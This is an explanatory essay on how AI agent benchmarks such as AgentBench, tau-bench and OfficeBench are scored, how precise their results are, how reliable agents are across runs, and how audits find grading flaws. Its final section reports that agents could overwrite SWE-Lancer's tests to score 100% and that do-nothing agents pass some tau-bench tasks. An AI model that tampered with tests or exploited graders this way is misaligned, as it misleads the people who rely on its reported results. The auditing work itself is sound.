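### How GPT-4 got an overall score of 4.01

AgentBench combines the eight results into one number. A plain average would depend heavily on subsets with high scores, such as shopping, so Liu and colleagues first divide each score by the average of the 27 models on that subset. If s is an agent's score on a subset and m is the models' average, then

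overall score = (s₁/m₁ + s₂/m₂ + … + s₈/m₈) / 8

| | GPT-4's score | Average of 27 models | GPT-4's score divided by the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 42.4 | 10.8 | 3.93 |
| Database | 32.0 | 13.0 | 2.46 |
| Knowledge graph | 58.8 | 13.9 | 4.23 |
| Card game | 74.5 | 12.0 | 6.21 |
| Puzzles | 16.6 | 3.5 | 4.74 |
| Household | 78.0 | 13.0 | 6.00 |
| Web shopping | 61.1 | 30.7 | 1.99 |
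| Web browsing | 29.0 | 11.6 | 2.50 |

The last column adds up to 32.06, and dividing by eight gives a score of 4.01. This score, which is not a percentage, means that GPT-4 did about four times as well as the average model of 2023.

GPT-4's 16.6 on the puzzles adds more than twice as much to the total as its 61.1 on shopping, because one point on the puzzles weighs as much as 8.8 points on shopping (30.7 divided by 3.5). Shopping points arguably deserve less weight, since a simple rule that buys the first search result scored 45.6 in the original WebShop. But the puzzles have a high weight because the models of 2023 were bad at them (eleven of the 27 scored zero), not because of how important or informative they are.

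The weights depend on which models were used to set them. If Liu and colleagues had used only the eight commercial models, a puzzle point would have been worth about seven shopping points. They kept the original weights for later models so that scores would remain comparable, but the puzzles make up a larger share of the overall score as models improve. A perfect agent would score about 10.1, with more than a third of that coming from 50 puzzles hosted and judged by GPT-3.5, and only 4% from shopping.

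### Later versions and results

The 2024 conference version of AgentBench has 100 browsing tasks instead of 177, which reduces the total from 1,091 tasks to 1,014. Liu and colleagues also made the test data public, so later models may have seen the tasks in training. They added two models, Claude 3 Opus (overall score 3.11) and GLM-4 (2.89). Claude 3 Opus scored 51.7% on the database tasks, much better than GPT-4, but only 27.9 on shopping, less than half of GPT-3.5's 64.1.

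*AGENTRL* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a function-calling edition, converting five of the subsets so that the agent acts through tool calls instead of labelled text. In the database subset, for example, one function runs an SQL command and another submits the final answer. The overall result is a plain average of the five success rates, so it can't be compared with GPT-4's 4.01.

| | Household | Database | Knowledge graph | Operating system | Shopping | Average |
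|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.3% | 54.3% | 49.3% | 38.5% | 27.8% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5 | 65.4% | 63.2% | 64.1% | 34.5% | 33.7% | 52.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 61.1% | 68.5% | 59.8% | 36.5% | 40.1% | 53.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, extended reasoning | 54.1% | 68.4% | 38.2% | 53.1% | 36.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, extended reasoning | 69.0% | 68.4% | 64.4% | 51.0% | 38.3% | 58.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32.1% | 55.8% | 33.8% | 37.0% | 27.5% | 37.2% |
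| Qwen2.5-32B after training on the five subsets | 94.5% | 70.4% | 77.0% | 51.7% | 58.6% | 70.4% |

The format problem has nearly disappeared from the database subset. Even Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small model without special training, ended 96% of its database episodes normally and succeeded in 48%. Most of its failures were therefore wrong answers or wrong changes to the table.

On the household tasks, by contrast, the 14-billion-parameter model completed only 9%. In one that Zhang and colleagues examined, it kept trying actions without using the tool that submits them. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, could not produce valid tool calls for these tasks until the researchers showed it an example. GPT-4o completed 28% of the tasks, while the older GPT-4 completed 78% in 2023 with an example in its prompt. GPT-4o is unlikely to have known less than GPT-4 about where people keep household objects,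 so its lower score also suggests a problem with the interface.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) got equally strange rankings when they ran several models on six of the original subsets for *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*. GPT-3.5 completed 57.3% of the database tasks, compared with 36.7% for a model of the same name in 2023. It also beat the much newer GPT-5-mini on operating system tasks, 34.0% to 29.9%, and on shopping, 46.0 to 36.2. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o-mini both scored zero in web browsing, but GPT-4o-mini's score rose to 16.5% when the researchers renamed the actions, so a zero may come from a mismatch between the model and the interface.

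These results do not show what the best models of late 2026 can do. In April 2026, Steel's AgentBench leaderboard still listed the trained Qwen2.5-32B first, with a score of 70.4% from October 2025. Developers of newer models may have stopped using AgentBench or may not have submitted their results.

### Does the overall score measure one ability?

Some evidence suggests that a general ability underlies the eight results. GPT-4 came first on six of them, and in 2023 the commercial models averaged 2.15 overall, compared with 0.51 for the openly available ones. But all eight subsets also required replies in a prescribed format, and the better models were better at this too, so the shared ability may partly be skill at following format instructions.

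Training that improves a model on one subset can lower its score on another, which suggests that the subsets don't mainly measure one ability. Code Llama is a version of Llama 2 with extra training on program code. At 13 billion parameters, it scored 43.8 on shopping, compared with 25.3 for Llama 2, but 0.0 on the card game, compared with 26.4. The test had only 20 card games, so the exact size of that drop means little. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on code helps with fixed procedures and may harm more general thinking.

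Extended reasoning had a similarly mixed effect on Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the function-calling edition. It raised the operating system score by 17 points and lowered the knowledge graph score by 22, but the average changed by only three. Training on one task also carried over poorly to another. A model that Zhang and colleagues trained only on shopping completed none of the household chores.

Models with nearly the same overall score can also be good at different things. In 2023, the first Claude model scored 2.44 overall and GPT-3.5 scored 2.32. Claude completed 58% of the household tasks and GPT-3.5 completed 16%, but GPT-3.5 solved 33% of the operating system tasks and Claude solved 10%. The overall ranking would have been a poor guide for someone choosing between them to manage a Linux server.

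## How many tasks a benchmark has and how precise its score is

Premise 3 is that a benchmark has enough tasks and that they are representative enough. The number of tasks ranges from 20 card games in one AgentBench subset to 500 test requests in WebShop, and the reason for the number differs by benchmark.

### Where the numbers come from

Liu and colleagues chose 1,091 test tasks and 269 development tasks for AgentBench to keep the number of model calls close to MMLU's. Long tasks use many of these calls. They estimate that a card game takes 30 turns, a household chore 35 and a shopping request five. The test set includes only 300 of the 1,599 database tasks and 150 of the 1,663 knowledge graph questions they had prepared.

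WebShop has 12,087 requests because Yao and colleagues wanted to train agents as well as test them. They used 10,587 for training, 1,000 for development and 500 for testing. Human shoppers attempted all 500 test requests.

OfficeBench has 300 tasks, of which 93 need one application, 95 need two and 112 need three. Wang and colleagues asked annotators to think up tasks for every pair of applications. There are 28 pairs if System is left out, so each has three or four two-application tasks on average. Adding an application to such tasks produced the three-application ones. The total seems to come from this procedure and not from a target for precision.

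Tau-bench is small because its tasks are slow to write. The tau-bench paper says its 115 retail and 50 airline tasks trade quantity for quality, and argues that a small set of good tasks, run several times, can reveal a lot about an agent. Checking the retail tasks took more than 4,600 trial episodes, about 40 times as many as one run of the finished retail test. Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026), in *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, explain that researchers rerun old tasks instead of adding new ones because each new task needs a customer story, database entries, tools, rules and an answer key that all fit together.

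In 2024, each tau-bench retail episode cost 38 cents for the GPT-4o agent and 23 cents for the customer simulated by GPT-4. The tau-bench paper gives a cost of about $200 for one run of the retail tasks, but 115 tasks at 61 cents each come to about $70. The higher figure is consistent with three runs, the minimum used for the paper's main results. About 96% of the agent's cost came from the text it read, mainly the policy and the tool definitions.

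### The margin of error

Suppose that the tasks are a random sample from a large pool of possible tasks, which is the assumption that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, starts from. Let p be the agent's average chance of passing a task from the pool. Its score on a randomly chosen task is then 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p. The variance of this score, meaning its average squared distance from p, is

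p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured success rate and p, is the square root of the result:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

About 95% of samples of n tasks give a success rate within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, p. When p is close to 50%, this margin is about 1.96 × 0.5 / √n, or 98/√n percentage points.

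| Test | Tasks | 95% margin near a score of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| AgentBench, card games | 20 | ±22 points |
| AgentBench, household | 50 | ±14 |
| tau-bench, airline | 50 | ±14 |
| tau-bench, retail | 115 | ±9 |
| OfficeBench | 300 | ±6 |
| WebShop | 500 | ±4 |

Halving a score's margin of error requires four times as many tasks. A margin of three percentage points would require about 1,070 tasks. If each took two hours to write, as AgentBench's tasks based on Stack Overflow questions did, writing them all would take more than 2,100 hours.

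The margin is a little smaller for scores further from 50%. GPT-4 completed 78% of AgentBench's household tasks, with a margin of about 11 points, and the first Claude model completed 58%. The standard error of the difference between two separately measured scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. The margin for the difference between these two scores is therefore 18 points, so even GPT-4's 20-point lead only just exceeds it. The first Claude led its successor, Claude 2, by four points, or two tasks.

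The card game score combines wins with damage, so it can take values between 0 and 1, and Miller points out that the formula tends to give too wide a margin for such scores. The margin on GPT-4's score of 74.5 is therefore at most 19 points, which is still very large for a result that counts for an eighth of AgentBench's overall score.

The formula is also unreliable for scores near 0% or 100%. Nine of the 27 models completed none of the household tasks, so the formula gives them a margin of zero. But a model that could complete nearly 6% of such tasks would still fail all 50 about one time in 20.

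Tasks may also not be independent. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error. OfficeBench has a mild form of the problem, since an agent that can't do a two-application task will probably also fail the longer version. Its true margin of error is therefore probably somewhat wider than six points.

Many published scores have no margin of error, according to *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for calculating one. The margins that are published may be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors from typical evaluation methods are 40 to 60% too small, which would make the correct margins about 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

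### What repeated runs can and cannot fix

A score can be off because the benchmark happens to contain easy or hard tasks, or because the agent was lucky or unlucky on the tasks it got. Miller's formula separates the two. Let xᵢ be the agent's chance of passing task i on one attempt. If the agent attempts each of n tasks K times, the variance of its average score is

[Var(x) + E(x(1 − x)) / K] / n

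Var(x) measures how much the chance of success differs from task to task. E(x(1 − x)) is the average variance due to luck within a task. K divides only the second term, so repeated runs reduce only the error from luck, while adding tasks reduces both sources of error.

In Miller's example, the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first term is then 1/12 and the second is 1/6 for a single run. Four runs reduce the sum from 1/4 to 1/8, which halves the variance, and no number of runs can bring it below 1/12. For a small benchmark, this works out as follows:

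| Tasks | Runs of each | Episodes | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | ±13.9 points |
| 50 | 4 | 200 | ±9.8 |
| 50 | Unlimited | Unlimited | ±8.0 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | ±6.9 |

In the example, 200 different tasks run once each give a more precise estimate than 50 tasks run any number of times. The size of the advantage depends on the agent. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) describes this with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that comes from differences between tasks, which is one-third in the example. It is 100% for an agent that always passes some tasks and always fails the rest, so repeated runs add no precision. If the agent had a 50% chance of passing every task, the correlation would be zero, and rerunning an old task would improve precision as much as adding a new one.

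Four runs of the retail tasks produce 460 episodes, and under the assumptions of Miller's example, the score has a margin of error of 6.5 points. A common mistake is to count every episode as a separate, independent task, which would give a margin of 4.6 points.

*VitaBench* (2025), a test with simulated food delivery, restaurant and travel services, examines how many runs are enough. Tasks were run 32 times, and the averages of smaller numbers of runs were compared with the average of all 32. Using four runs instead of one reduced the mean squared error by 77.5%. The main experiments used four runs because the further gain from eight was judged too small to justify the extra runs.

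This figure concerns only luck within tasks, because the tasks were the same throughout. It also follows almost entirely from arithmetic. Whatever the agent or the tasks, averaging four independent runs reduces the squared error from luck by 75%, and drawing the four from a set of 32 raises the reduction to 77.4%. The experiment therefore can't show that four runs are enough, because that depends on how large the error was to begin with and how small a difference one wants to detect.

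In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary between runs. They ran 12 combinations of model, scaffold and settings ten times each on 500 software repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Each combination's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature (the amount of randomness in the model's choice of words) to zero did not help, because small differences in how the hardware does its calculations can still change a word. Two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text, and the agent then tried a different solution.

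The standard deviation between runs was mostly between one and two points. If it is 1.5 points, two agents must each be run about nine times to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of two points between them, and about 36 times for a difference of one point. If results on each task varied as much on the 50 airline tasks as on the 500 tasks here, the standard deviation would be about three times as large, because it grows with the square root of the tenfold reduction in tasks. In tau-bench, a single retail run by GPT-4o scored 65.2%, four points above its average over several runs.

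Both of these experiments leave out the error from the choice of tasks, which Miller's formula includes. A developer can ignore that error when checking whether a new version does better on exactly these 50 tasks, but a shop manager who wants to know how it will do on other requests has to take it into account.

Nakash and colleagues found a way to look for failures with fewer full runs. Their program saves a conversation partway through and continues it with a different customer reply, so the agent doesn't have to repeat the beginning. On the airline tasks, two full runs plus four continuations per task found failures in 43 tasks, compared with 40 for six full runs. Because the program chooses replies that differ from the original, the share of continuations that fail doesn't estimate how often the agent fails with ordinary customers.

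### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

If two agents attempt the same tasks, one can compare them task by task. Tasks that are hard for one agent are usually hard for the other too, so an unlucky selection lowers both scores and has less effect on the difference. Miller gives the standard error of the difference as

SE(difference) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

where r is the correlation between the two agents' scores across tasks. When r is zero, this is the ordinary formula for two separate tests. The higher the correlation, the smaller the error.

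In an invented example, agent A passes 70 of the 115 retail tasks and agent B passes 58, a difference of 10.4 points. Treated as separate tests, the two scores have a margin of 12.8 points for the difference, so A's lead could be luck. The results for individual tasks show more:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 50 | 20 |
| A fails | 8 | 37 |

The agents had the same result on 87 tasks, so those tasks don't help decide between them. Of the other 28, A won 20 and B won eight. The correlation between their results is about 0.5, which reduces the margin of error to 8.8 points, now less than A's lead. This comparison needs no extra episodes, but it does need the results for each task, which a leaderboard with only overall scores doesn't provide.

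By the same reasoning, a lead of fewer than six tasks in a single run of each agent can't meet the usual standard for statistical significance, a probability of less than one in 20, however many tasks the benchmark has. Wang and colleagues write that Llama 3, which passed 27.3% of the OfficeBench tasks, "surpasses" Gemini 1.5 Pro, which passed 26.0%. The gap is four tasks out of 300. The evidence for Llama 3 would be strongest if it passed every task that Gemini passed, plus four more. Even then, if the agents were equally good, all four differences would favour the same agent one time in eight.

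GPT-4o's gain of eight tasks from the switch_app operation could meet that standard only if the two versions of the agent had different results on no more than 12 of the 300 tasks. So few differences seems unlikely, since agents often get different results even when nothing has changed.

Comparing many agents also makes it more likely that some differences will appear by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that K models form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so AgentBench's 27 models form 351. If all the models were equally good, testing every pair at the one-in-20 standard would produce about 18 false differences on average. The paper addresses this by analysing all the models in one statistical model instead of testing each pair separately.

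### Whether a few good tasks are enough

Tau-bench has fewer but better tasks, which works well for detecting large differences between models. In the retail domain, GPT-4o scored 61.2% and GPT-3.5 scored 20.0%, and 115 tasks are plenty to show which is better. They are too few to show whether GPT-4o is better than GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 57.7%, because that gap is about four tasks.

Carefully checking the answer keys can remove errors that adding tasks would not. If a tenth of the keys are wrong, a benchmark ten times as large with the same share of wrong keys will be just as misleading. Repeated runs also help by showing how consistently an agent passes the same task.

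Whether a benchmark's tasks represent the work that real customers and employees bring depends on where the tasks come from, not on their number or quality.

| Benchmark | Where the tasks come from |
|---|---|
| tau-bench | Scripts by the researchers for invented customers |
| OfficeBench | Ideas from annotators, with synthetic documents |
| WebShop | Requests by crowd workers who were looking at a product and its attributes |
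| AgentBench | Stack Overflow questions, tasks by language models, games, puzzles and earlier research collections |

None of the four benchmarks is a log of real requests or a random sample from one. AgentBench's operating system tasks come closest because they draw on questions from Stack Overflow users who needed help, but annotators picked challenging ones from a list sorted by number of likes. WebShop has the best statistics, with a random test set of 500, but its four-point margin of error applies only to requests that crowd workers wrote while they could see the answer.

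*VitaBench* is closer to real use because it bases every task on several real requests and its customer profiles on anonymised data from real users. But it combines the requests into larger tasks and adds unsuitable options to make the search harder, so its scores don't estimate the share of ordinary orders that an agent would handle correctly.

The mix of tasks can change a score by more than the margin of error. GPT-4o scored 47% overall on OfficeBench, where the largest group in the annotators' mix is tasks that need three applications, and GPT-4o did by far the worst on those. If 70% of an office's requests needed one application, 20% two and 10% three, GPT-4o's success rates for the three groups would give an overall score of 59%, which is 12 points higher, or twice the benchmark's margin of error. An office that knew its own mix could reweight the scores in this way, but this would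 not correct for differences between its requests and the benchmark's tasks within each group.

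## Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Premise 4 is that the result repeats. An agent with a success rate of 60% might pass the same 60% of tasks on every run, or it might have a 60% chance of passing each task on each attempt. Two measures help distinguish these cases. Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all of k independent attempts at the same task succeed, averaged over tasks. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of the k attempts succeeds, averaged the same way. Researchers already used pass@k for programming tests, and Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with tau-bench. For a single attempt, both equal the ordinary success rate.

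### Estimating both from the same runs

Suppose an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times. The tau-bench paper estimates the two measures by considering every possible group of k runs out of the n:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − average over tasks of C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. The first fraction is the share of groups with only successes, and the second is the share with only failures.

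If an agent succeeds at a task in six of eight runs, 15 of the 70 possible groups of four runs contain only successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or about 0.21. Only two runs failed, so every group of four includes a success, and pass@4 is 1.

| k | pass^k | pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 |

A simpler method is to raise the observed success rate to the power of k, which gives 0.75⁴, or about 0.32. This estimate is too high on average, because a lucky set of runs raises the fourth power by more than an equally unlucky set lowers it. Counting groups avoids the bias but requires at least k runs of each task.

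### When one success is enough

Pass@k suits work in which someone can pick out the good attempt. A programmer can have an agent write ten versions of a function, run the tests and keep one that passes. But if a customer service agent refunds the wrong order on the first attempt, a correct refund on the second doesn't undo the mistake. Anthropic therefore recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents whose users expect the same quality every time.

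Pass@k can also make a poor agent look good. Marc Brooker (2026) illustrates this on *Marc's Blog* with a 20-sided die, which lands on any given number 5% of the time. The chance of rolling that number at least once is 72% in 25 rolls (pass@25) and 99.4% in 100 rolls (pass@100). Brooker still accepts the measure for simple tasks with a reliable checker and no person waiting for the result.

### What GPT-4o's retail scores imply

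In 2024, GPT-4o passed 61.2% of the tau-bench retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8, the rate of succeeding on all eight attempts at the same task, was under 25%. This steep drop would have been much larger if all the tasks were equally hard, because an agent with a 61% chance on every task would succeed eight times in a row only about 2% of the time (0.61 to the eighth power).

The difference comes from uneven difficulty. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance on one task and a 30% chance on another, for an average of 60%. Its chance of two successes in a row is 81% on the first task and 9% on the second, which averages 45%, while 0.6² is only 36%. In general, if x is the agent's chance of passing a given task,

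pass^2 = (pass^1)² + Var(x)

where Var(x) is the variance in the chance of success between tasks, the same quantity as in Miller's formula for the margin of error. For larger k, the easy tasks dominate even more.

Several invented sets of tasks would give a 61% success rate:

| Chance of success on each task | pass^1 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 61% on every task | 61% | 2% |
| 100% on a fifth, 65% on three-fifths, 10% on a fifth | 61% | 22% |
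| 100% on a quarter, 48% on the rest | 61% | 25% |
| 100% on 61% of tasks, 0% on the rest | 61% | 61% |

GPT-4o must therefore have solved a sizeable group of retail tasks almost every time. The two scores alone don't show that it rarely solved others, because the third row fits them nearly as well as the second. But in Yao and colleagues' trial runs with GPT-4 Turbo, the retail tasks varied widely in difficulty.

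Anthropic gives the example of an agent with a 75% success rate, which passes three times in a row 42% of the time. For the same reason, the 42% figure holds only if every task is equally hard. If difficulty varied between tasks and the average success rate were still 75%, the figure would be higher.

*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the tau-bench family to Southeast Asian languages, separates consistency from ability by dividing pass^k by the success rate on one attempt. The ratio is the chance that an agent that has just passed a randomly chosen task will also pass it on the next k − 1 attempts. For GPT-4o in retail, the chance of passing all of the next seven attempts was less than 41%, so one success was poor evidence that the agent could be relied on even for the same request.

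### What changes from one run to the next

Each repetition of a tau-bench task starts with the same script, policy and database, so runs differ only in what the agent and the simulated customer, both language models, write. Yao and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for the agent and 1 for the customer. Much of the variation may therefore begin with the customer, who might mention two requests at once in one run and only the first in another.

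An agent's behavior can also vary without a simulated customer, as it did at temperature 0 in the software repair runs by Bjarnason and colleagues. In tau-bench, the agent's own variation is hard to separate from the simulated customer's, because a small change in the agent's wording can change the customer's reply, which then changes the agent's next step. A low pass^k may mean that the agent is erratic, that it copes badly with variations in conversation, or that the simulated customer sometimes makes mistakes.

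Shi and colleagues limit one of these sources of variation in the banking tasks by scripting the customer's reactions at the decisive points. Two runs can still differ in wording, but they are less likely to differ in what the customer wants.

### One customer eight times or eight customers once

The tau-bench paper says an agent should be consistent "across different kinds of users with the same request". Its pass^k test covers only part of this, because every run of a task uses the same script. In the Mei Davis task, for example, the customer is always sad but brief, and the items are always the same bottle, pet bed and chair. So pass^8 measures how the agent handles eight conversations with that customer, but doesn't test how it would handle a similar request from someone who is angry, writes in a second language or has five orders to search through.

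Pass^8 also differs from the chance of serving the next eight customers without a mistake, because those customers would bring different requests. If each request is a random draw from the same pool of tasks, GPT-4o's chance of handling all eight correctly is 0.61 to the eighth power, or 2%, however much the tasks vary in difficulty. Easy tasks raise pass^8 above that figure because the agent gets the same easy task eight times.

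A shop manager can estimate how many of 1,000 customers the agent will fail from the ordinary success rate alone, provided that the tasks are representative. Pass^k helps the manager judge whether a kind of request that worked in testing will keep working, and therefore which requests are safe to hand over to the agent.

### Recent results

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, including retail orders, hotel bookings and insurance claims. They reset the database before every attempt so that a refund left over from one run could not affect the next.

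| Test | Agent | One attempt | Every attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau-bench retail, 2024 | GPT-4o | 61.2% | Under 25% (8 attempts) |
| Banking, March 2026 | Best result on each measure | 25.5% | 13.4% (4 attempts) |
| 507 business tasks, August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% (20 attempts) |
| 507 business tasks, August 2026 | Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% (20 attempts) |
| 507 business tasks, August 2026 | Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% (20 attempts) |

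Claude Opus 5 led Kimi K3 by nine points on a single attempt and by 30 points when all 20 attempts had to succeed. After one success on a task, Claude had about a 71% chance of passing all of the next 19 attempts, compared with 31% for Kimi. These figures are probably a little too high. Some don't correspond to a whole number of tasks (17.6% of 507 is 89.2), which suggests that Li and colleagues raised each task's success rate to the 20th power rather than counting the tasks an agent passed every time. A task with 19 successes in 20 attempts would then add 0.36 to the total instead of zero.

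Qwen3.8-27B passed 89% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but it passed few of them reliably.

An agent's average score can stay steady across runs while its results on individual tasks vary. *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, ran the model GLM-5.1 five times. The overall quality score had a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100, but of 32 test cases, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), which tests voice agents, differences between scenarios explained only 27 to 31% of the variance in task completion, less than variation between attempts at the same scenario.

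Other failures occur on every attempt. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical work, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero on one group of tasks, and the best reached 0.11. On another group, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3. This means the agent passed each task on either all three attempts or none, so retrying the failed tasks would not have helped.

### Princeton's reliability measures

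Repeating a result is only one part of reliability for Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. Their project at Princeton University borrows four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

| Dimension | Question | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing on every run? | Variation in results, actions and costs |
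| Predictability | Does the agent know when it has failed? | Its stated confidence, compared with its results |
| Robustness | Does it cope with small changes and faults? | Accuracy under those conditions, divided by ordinary accuracy |
| Safety | How often and how badly does it break rules? | Share of tasks with violations, multiplied by their average severity and subtracted from 1 |

The overall score is the average of the first three. Safety stays separate because an average could hide a rare but serious harm.

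For tau-bench, Rabanser and colleagues used the 26 airline tasks that an earlier audit had found free of errors. They ran each task five times without changes. In other runs, they either paraphrased each instruction in five ways, with realistic typos and abbreviations, or changed the names and formats of data, for example by writing 14:00 as 2:00 PM. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then checked the conversation for violations such as a wrong refund or a skipped identity check, although its judgements may contain errors.

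In another condition, tool calls fail with a probability of 20%. According to the published pseudocode, the test program itself retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery, so only about 2% of calls would return a fault to the agent. The nearly perfect scores of most models on this measure are therefore weak evidence that they can handle broken tools.

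An agent's consistency on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs it passed. The score is 1 if the agent always passes or always fails, 0.36 for four passes out of five, and 0.04 for three out of five. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that an earlier version of the formula mistakenly gave zero to every task with mixed results, so older consistency scores are lower and can't be compared with current ones.

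### Has reliability kept up with accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and concluded that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Reliability gains were moderate on tau-bench and very small on GAIA, which tests agents on research questions using the web and files. Princeton's results pages for *Claude 3 Haiku*, *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* show this pattern on the airline tasks. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published scores, which are consistent with three runs of each task, not five.

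| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Consistency of results | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Predictability | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Safety | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Tasks with the same result every time | 19 of 26 | 20 of 26 | 21 of 26 |
| Tasks passed every time | 1 to 3 | 12 or 13 | 18 or 19 |

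Accuracy almost quadrupled from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, while consistency rose by only 0.07. But the consistency formula scores steady failure the same as steady success, and Claude 3 Haiku was consistent mainly because it failed most of the tasks every time. Pass^3 rose from at most 12% to about 70%. An airline that wants its passengers served correctly every time would care more about that increase than about the rise in consistency.

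Rabanser and colleagues deliberately separate consistency from accuracy. If two agents both pass 80% of tasks, the one that always fails the same tasks is easier to use safely, because its owner can find those tasks and give them to people. This argument is sound for agents with similar accuracy. It is less useful for comparing a weak model with a strong one, which complicates the finding that small models are often as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that large models vary more because they know more ways to solve a task, but some small models may just fail more consistently.

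Predictability has the opposite problem, since it tends to rise with accuracy. It is 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence and its result (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure). An agent that always reported 100% confidence would get a predictability score equal to its accuracy. GPT-5.5 scored 0.844, but it would have scored 0.837 by reporting 79.5% confidence on every task, even though that would not have shown which passengers it had failed.

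A separate measure, discrimination, is the chance that the agent is more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would give 0.5. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.41, GPT-5.2 scored 0.57 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.72. An airline could use GPT-5.5's confidence to choose conversations for a human to check, but would still miss many failures.

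## Whether a pass means the task was done

An agent can get the same wrong grade on every run. Premise 1 is that the tasks require the ability their authors say they test, and premise 2 is that the grader passes every finished task and no others. Auditors have looked for both undeserved passes and undeserved failures.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues wrote a checklist for finding such errors. They began with 78 benchmarks that eight leading AI developers used to present new models between January 2024 and March 2025, or that had won awards at conferences. They narrowed these to 17 that test agents, then chose ten that have public code and together cover all the main abilities and grading methods. WebShop, AgentBench and OfficeBench were not among the 17.

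The checklist has 10 items on task validity, 20 on outcome validity and 13 on how a benchmark reports its results. The outcome items depend on the grading method. For example, if a grader searches the agent's messages for a required text, it should detect a "not" in front of that text, and an agent should not be able to pass by listing every possible answer. The researchers scored each benchmark 1 or 0 on every item that applied and ran experiments to measure the faults they found.

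Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten fell short in reporting. Only GAIA had published a score for a trivial agent, and only MLE-bench, a test of machine learning skills, had reported statistical significance.

| Benchmark | Fault | Possible effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| tau-bench, airline | An agent that does nothing passes some tasks | 38 points too high |
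| SWE-Lancer (programming jobs) | The agent can overwrite the tests | 100% without solving any task |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | 31 points too high |
| WebArena (use of websites) | The grader ignores wrong extra text and accepts some empty answers | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low |

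Some of these figures are worst cases. The SWE-Lancer figure is the score an agent could get by tampering with the tests, and it does not mean that any published score was obtained that way.

A checklist can also miss faults, because some items rely on what a benchmark's developers wrote about their own checks. Tau-bench got full marks for correct answer keys because its paper describes checking them by hand. A later audit found problems in almost half of the airline tasks.

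### Passing by doing nothing

A slide from Zhu's talk, *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, shows a customer who wants to cancel a ticket and get a refund. A competent agent looks up the ticket, finds that it is non-refundable and refuses. The database should therefore end up unchanged, which is also the result if a program stops immediately. That program gets full marks unless the task also requires particular text in the agent's messages.

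Zhu and colleagues found that a do-nothing agent passes 19 of the 50 airline tasks (38%). They also tried a trivial agent that sends the customer the entire contents of the database. It passes the same tasks, plus those in which nothing should change and the required text is short, such as "4", because a plain text search finds that text in the data.

| | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that does nothing | 38% | 6.0% |
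| Agent that recites the database | 40% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | 35.2% | 61.2% |

Both trivial agents beat GPT-4o in the airline domain. They also do the same thing every time, so their pass^8 equals their success rate.

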